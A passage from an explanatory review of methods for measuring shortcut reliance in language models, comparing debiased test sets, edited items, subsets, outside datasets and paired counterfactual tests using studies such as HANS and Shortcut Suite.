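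They tested four models trained on MNLI, including BERT. All four were almost always right when the rule gave the right answer. When the rule gave the wrong answer, most of their scores were below 10 per cent, although guessing would give 50. A score this far below chance is better evidence of a shortcut than an ordinary drop in accuracy would be, because a model that simply could not interpret the sentences would get about half of them right.

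BERT failed more often on some types of sentence pair than others. It scored 0 per cent on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". It scored 49 per cent on pairs such as "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" and "The doctor resigned", where the first sentence doesn't entail the second.

A low score on new items may also mean that the model lacks the ability those items require. McCoy and colleagues think this is not the main explanation for BERT, because earlier work had found that it could do grammatical tasks that require telling subjects from objects. Adding HANS-like examples to the training data also made the failures less severe. They therefore mostly blame the original training data, which did too little to train the models to use word order.

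### Edited versions of existing items

*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced Shortcut Suite, which has six shortcut sets. Three come from HANS, and the researchers made the other three by editing a balanced set of 3,000 MNLI items, each labelled "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral".

The negation edit adds a statement such as "and green is not red" to the second sentence, to see whether the model associates "not" with "contradiction". The repetition edit adds a phrase such as "and red is red" five times to one of the sentences. The style edit rewrites the first sentence in Biblical English. The table shows accuracy without worked examples in the prompt.

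| Model | Unedited | Negation | Repetition | Biblical style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.6% | 54.3% | 67.4% | 70.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 76.2% | 53.1% | 56.2% | 62.5% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 54.3% | 54.6% | 55.4% | 53.8% |

GPT-4 lost 31.3 points when the edit added a negation, but it also lost 18.2 points when the edit repeated phrases that contain no negation. Part of the larger loss may therefore come from adding strange text of any kind. The negation edit also may not always preserve the answer. Logically, adding a true statement to an entailed sentence leaves it entailed, but a careful reader could answer "neutral" because the first sentence doesn't mention colours.

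Yuan and colleagues report that LLaMA2-Chat-13B answered "contradiction" more often after the negation edit, so some of its answers must have changed, even though the model seems unaffected when judged by accuracy.

Each edited item has an unedited counterpart, so the researchers could have counted the changed answers, but they don't report a count. If each model answered the same items in both versions, the limits from the previous section imply that the change rate after the negation was between about 31 and 60 per cent for GPT-4 and between 0.3 and 91 per cent for LLaMA2-Chat-13B.

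The HANS part of Shortcut Suite has a clear example of a result that may reflect inability to do the task rather than reliance on a shortcut. With three worked examples in the prompt, ChatGLM3-6B got every HANS item right when the answer was "entailment" and every other one wrong. This pattern could come from complete reliance on word overlap, but the model may instead have answered "entailment" to almost everything, with or without overlap, because it scored only 35.6 per cent on the unedited MNLI items, where guessing would give 33.3.

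An earlier study, *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2023), had better controls for the effect of the edit itself. The researchers put a cue, such as the word "movie", into the prompt's worked examples with one label, and then added it to test items with another label. GPT2-large's accuracy on a set of film reviews fell from 63.46 to 22.01 per cent. When the cue was only in the worked examples, accuracy on the three sentiment datasets changed by at most 6.4 points. When it was only in the test items, accuracy changed by under 4 points, so neither edit alone can explain a loss of more than 41 points.

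A small loss can also be misleading. The smaller GPT2-base lost only 0.21 points of accuracy on another set of film reviews, but it had started at 50.21 per cent. It could barely do the task to begin with, so its steady accuracy doesn't show that it understood the reviews.

### Subsets of an existing test set

A tester can also leave the items unchanged and sort them. Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023) did this in *Think Twice* with SQuAD, a set of questions that a model answers by selecting a phrase from a short passage. One suspected shortcut is to choose a phrase close to words that also appear in the question. They used a program to measure the distance between the right answer and the nearest question word in the passage, then split the items into short-distance and long-distance groups.

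Comparing accuracy on the two groups gives:

relative accuracy drop = (accuracy where the shortcut applies − accuracy elsewhere) / accuracy where the shortcut applies

Mikula and colleagues used a more cautious version in percentage points. They estimated a range for each group's accuracy by repeated sampling, then measured the gap between the two ranges, counting it as zero if they overlapped. This makes chance differences less likely to count as reliance. However, they also recommend choosing the dividing line that produces the largest gap, which makes chance differences more likely to count.

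The main weakness of this method is that it compares accuracy on different questions. Suppose a model scores 90 per cent where the shortcut applies and 75 per cent elsewhere, a relative drop of 16.7 per cent. If the tester then removes the cue from the first group, accuracy may fall only to 87 per cent, which means the cue raised accuracy on those questions by only 3 points. The other 12 points of the gap between the groups may reflect harder questions in the second group, or the cue may have pointed to wrong answers there. Accuracy on the two groups can't distinguish between these explanations.

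Mikula and colleagues address this problem by calculating the same gap for people, which they could do because several people had answered each question in SQuAD's validation set. People had a considerable gap for only one of the seven features, the length of the answer, because it is harder to decide exactly where a long answer begins and ends. Most models had about the same gap as people for this feature. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because some questions are hard for models and easy for people.

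The gap can also shrink because a model gets worse where the shortcut applies but no better elsewhere. Mikula and colleagues therefore report the gap together with accuracy on the weaker group.

### A shortcut planted in the training data

In the student workshop paper *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (2026), Divyajot Singh trained two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Singh planted a shortcut in a chosen share of the training examples by putting negative sentences in capitals and positive ones in lower case. This share is called the shortcut ratio.

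Llama's accuracy on clean test sentences fell from 93.2 per cent without the planted cue to 49.0 per cent at a shortcut ratio of 99 per cent. Gemma's fell from 91.8 to 60.2 per cent. Unequal difficulty is unlikely to explain these drops, since the test used clean sentences in both conditions. But the clean sentences may still have contained the cue for "positive", which was lower case. The standard version of the dataset, SST-2, is all in lower case. If the clean sentences were too, a model that relied on the cue would get about half of them right.

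In a comparison of remedies, the paper also reports 69.6 per cent for Llama at the same ratio. That experiment used 10,000 training examples, while the other apparently used 2,000. A ratio of 99 per cent leaves 100 clean examples in the larger set and 20 in the smaller, which may explain the difference. The results for the proposed remedy call for more caution, because the reported gain in accuracy is exactly 10.0 points in four separate comparisons.

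Singh also looked for signs of the shortcut inside the models. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property from a model's internal activity. One probe predicted the sentiment and another the cue, and the paper measures how closely their directions align:

entanglement = |cos(w, s)|

Here w and s are the lists of weights for the sentiment probe and the cue probe. The value is 0 when their directions are at right angles and 1 when they lie along the same line. Singh argues that a shortcut does the most harm when the value is high. It was high for capital letters and low for a cue that put "Speaker 1:" or "Speaker 2:" before each sentence. But with the speaker cue at a 99 per cent ratio, Llama's accuracy still differed by 30 points between sentences with a helpful cue and clean sentences. That was twice the gap for a word-overlap shortcut in MNLI, so a low value doesn't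 show that a shortcut is harmless.

The MNLI experiment shows how hard an accuracy gap can be to interpret. At a shortcut ratio of zero, Llama scored 17.1 points lower on pairs where overlap gave the right answer than on a balanced set. Singh attributes the gap to the balanced set being easier. However, the paper's description of the sampling implies that every training pair at this ratio contradicted the overlap rule, so the model may have learned the opposite rule.

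### Accuracy on outside datasets

Many researchers skip building a debiased test set and test the model on an existing dataset for the same task from another source, hoping that the shortcuts it has learned won't work there. Mikula and colleagues found that this can be misleading. One method for reducing reliance on the word-distance shortcut raised a BERT model's average score on three outside datasets by 2.8 points, but it also raised the model's measured reliance on the shortcut by 1.1 points.

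Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, examined the problem with ten models trained on SQuAD. Five were among the thirty most-downloaded question-answering models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. For each model, the researchers calculated the relative accuracy drop on SQuAD for five shortcuts:

- choosing an answer close to question words
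- choosing an answer that shares words with the question
- choosing an answer that shares rare keywords with the question
- choosing the first name or other entity of the type the question asks for
- choosing an answer of a typical length

They then ranked the models by their reliance on these shortcuts and by their accuracy on each of five outside datasets, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ. Without ties, the formula is:

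τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A value of 1 means that in every pair of models, the more accurate one relies less on shortcuts. A value of 0 means that the rankings agree on half the pairs, as unrelated rankings would on average.

The last column of the table comes from a second experiment, in which the researchers trained a RoBERTa-Large model on each dataset and measured its average relative drop on SQuAD.

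| Dataset | Correlation with shortcut reliance (τ) | Average drop after training on it |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.28% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.79% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.09% |
| SQuAD | 0.70 | 3.17% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.21% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.22% |

The paper's chart gives 0.81 for TriviaQA and 0.76 for AdversarialQA, but its table gives 0.87 and 0.78. The chart's figures are probably correct, because the results listed for each model reproduce them.

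In about nine in ten pairs of models, the model with higher accuracy on TriviaQA relied less on shortcuts. With NaturalQuestions, this was true of little more than half the pairs. Ordinary accuracy on SQuAD predicted reliance better than accuracy on NaturalQuestions or SearchQA did. Some of that agreement is unsurprising, because reliance was also measured on SQuAD.

Ten models are too few for fine comparisons. Unrelated rankings of ten models give values of about 0.5 or more, in either direction, roughly one time in twenty, so the order of the top four datasets could easily be due to chance. The average also hides differences between shortcuts. TriviaQA accuracy had a correlation of 0.78 with low reliance on word distance, but only 0.29 with low reliance on answer length. NaturalQuestions accuracy had a correlation of −0.47 with low reliance on answer length, so the more accurate models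 tended to rely on answer length more.

Which model looks best can depend on the dataset. T5-Large came first on both NewsQA and NaturalQuestions, but its average relative drop was 4.65 per cent, compared with 3.61 per cent for the ELECTRA-Large model that relied on the shortcuts least.

Štefánik and colleagues conclude from the second experiment that the same shortcuts recur across datasets. The models trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA had drops about five times as large as the SQuAD-trained model's. But they weren't trained on SQuAD, so some of the drop may be due to questions that were hard for other reasons. If the same shortcut works on an outside dataset, a model may score higher there by relying on it more.

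The study compares two accuracy-based measures on models trained on a single task. It doesn't count changed answers, so it can't show whether a model with a high change rate would also do badly on a debiased set.

### The same items with different cues

*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (October 2026) comes closer to combining the two approaches. Matton, Picard and colleagues asked six open models, with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, to judge whether 2,600 solutions to mathematics problems were correct. Each solution came with an opinion: "I think this solution is correct", "I think this solution is incorrect" or a statement that the user was unsure.

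The researchers assigned these opinions in three ways. In the matched set, 95 per cent of the wrong solutions came with the opinion "incorrect", compared with 5 per cent of the right ones. In the reversed set, 5 per cent of the wrong solutions and 95 per cent of the right ones came with that opinion. In the balanced set, each opinion was equally common among right and wrong solutions. All three sets contained the same solutions, so differences in difficulty can't affect the comparison.

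The study mainly reports AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen right solution a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value near 0 means that the model usually ranks them the wrong way round. These are the averages for the models before any extra training:

| Opinions | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Matched | 0.948 |
| None | 0.619 |
| Balanced | 0.549 |
| Reversed | 0.113 |

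The models looked like excellent graders with the matched opinions but could barely tell right solutions from wrong ones without any opinions. The last three rows could all be called debiased results, since the opinion doesn't lead to the right answer in any of them, but they measure different things. Removing the opinion shows what the model can do without it, balanced opinions add distraction, and reversed opinions mislead the model.

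The same models relied much less on gender when they classified biographies as those of attorneys or paralegals. Their AUROC was 0.814 when gender matched the usual pattern, 0.789 when gender was balanced and 0.762 when the pattern was reversed.

Matton and colleagues do not report change rates, although their method produces the answers needed to calculate them. The method runs the model on every version of an item and averages the predictions. For the mathematics problems, the average is the same whichever opinion the item originally had, so a paired test that swaps the opinions would find no changes. Yet with equal weights, AUROC was only 0.609. The method removed the models' reliance on the opinion, but they still lacked the mathematical ability to score higher.

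### When the two approaches agree

A simple case shows when a loss of accuracy matches the change rate. Suppose each question has two options, and a cue decides the model's answer on 20 per cent of the questions, regardless of their difficulty. On the rest, the model answers as it would without the cue, and its answers do not change at random.

| Accuracy without the cue | Direction of the cue | Loss of accuracy | Change rate |
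|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Always wrong | 18 points | 18% |
| 90% | Right half the time | 8 points | 10% |
| 60% | Always wrong | 12 points | 12% |
| 60% | Right half the time | 2 points | 10% |

If the cue always points to the wrong option, every change turns a right answer into a wrong one, so the loss of accuracy equals the change rate. If the cue is right half the time, some changes correct errors, and the loss is smaller than the change rate. The difference is greatest for weak models, which have more errors for the cue to correct. A balanced test set could therefore make a weak model look almost unaffected by a cue that changes one answer in five.

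When a question has more than two options, the change rate can exceed the loss of accuracy even if the cue is always wrong, because the model may switch from one wrong answer to another.

Brown and colleagues tested four real models as agent judges, and the judges rank in the same order by change rate and by loss of accuracy. Opus 4.7 is worst on both measures and Sonnet 4.6 is best. This wasn't strictly a debiased test, because the expert's note also corrected some errors. Four models are also too few to establish a general link, since two unrelated rankings of four models would be identical one time in 24.

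The approaches can also disagree when a model is consistently wrong. BERT answered "entailment" to every HANS item that swapped subject and object, so it scored zero on those items. It would probably still pass a paired test that replaced "judge" with "doctor" in both sentences, because that edit doesn't change the word overlap.

### What each approach costs

| Approach | Data | Right answers | What the tester must know |
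|---|---|---|---|
| New items | New sentences or templates | Needed, though templates can supply them | When the shortcut gives a wrong answer |
| Edited items, scored for accuracy | An edited version of each item | Needed, but reusable if the edit preserves them | Which feature to edit |
| Subsets | Enough items where the shortcut fails | Needed, usually already available | How to identify those items |
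| Outside dataset | An existing dataset | Needed, usually already available | Nothing about the shortcut, but the dataset may share it |
| Paired test with an answer-preserving edit | An edited version of each item | Not needed | Which feature to edit |

Templates make it easy to produce many items, but those items are similar. The 10,000 HANS items for each rule come from only ten templates, and BERT's scores varied greatly between templates. As with the 42 questions in the typing-error study, the test provides less independent evidence than the number of items suggests.

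Scoring subsets takes no new model runs if the tester has kept the model's answers. A paired test needs at least two runs per item, plus another for a repeat-run baseline. But an existing dataset may have too few items where the shortcut fails. Of the 291 paralegals in Matton and colleagues' test set of biographies, only 48 were men, so they had to change the gender in many biographies to create the balanced and reversed sets.

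Some cues are harder to edit than others. Replacing a sentence that states an opinion is easy and exact. To change the gender in a biography, Matton and colleagues had Claude Opus rewrite the names, pronouns and other signs of gender, and had Claude Sonnet check the result. They also ran five automatic checks on each rewrite and discarded any that still failed after one correction.

Some features, such as the length of the right answer, are hard to edit without changing the question, since a longer answer is usually a different answer. For such a shortcut, comparing accuracy across subsets may be the only practical test, even though questions with long answers may simply be harder.
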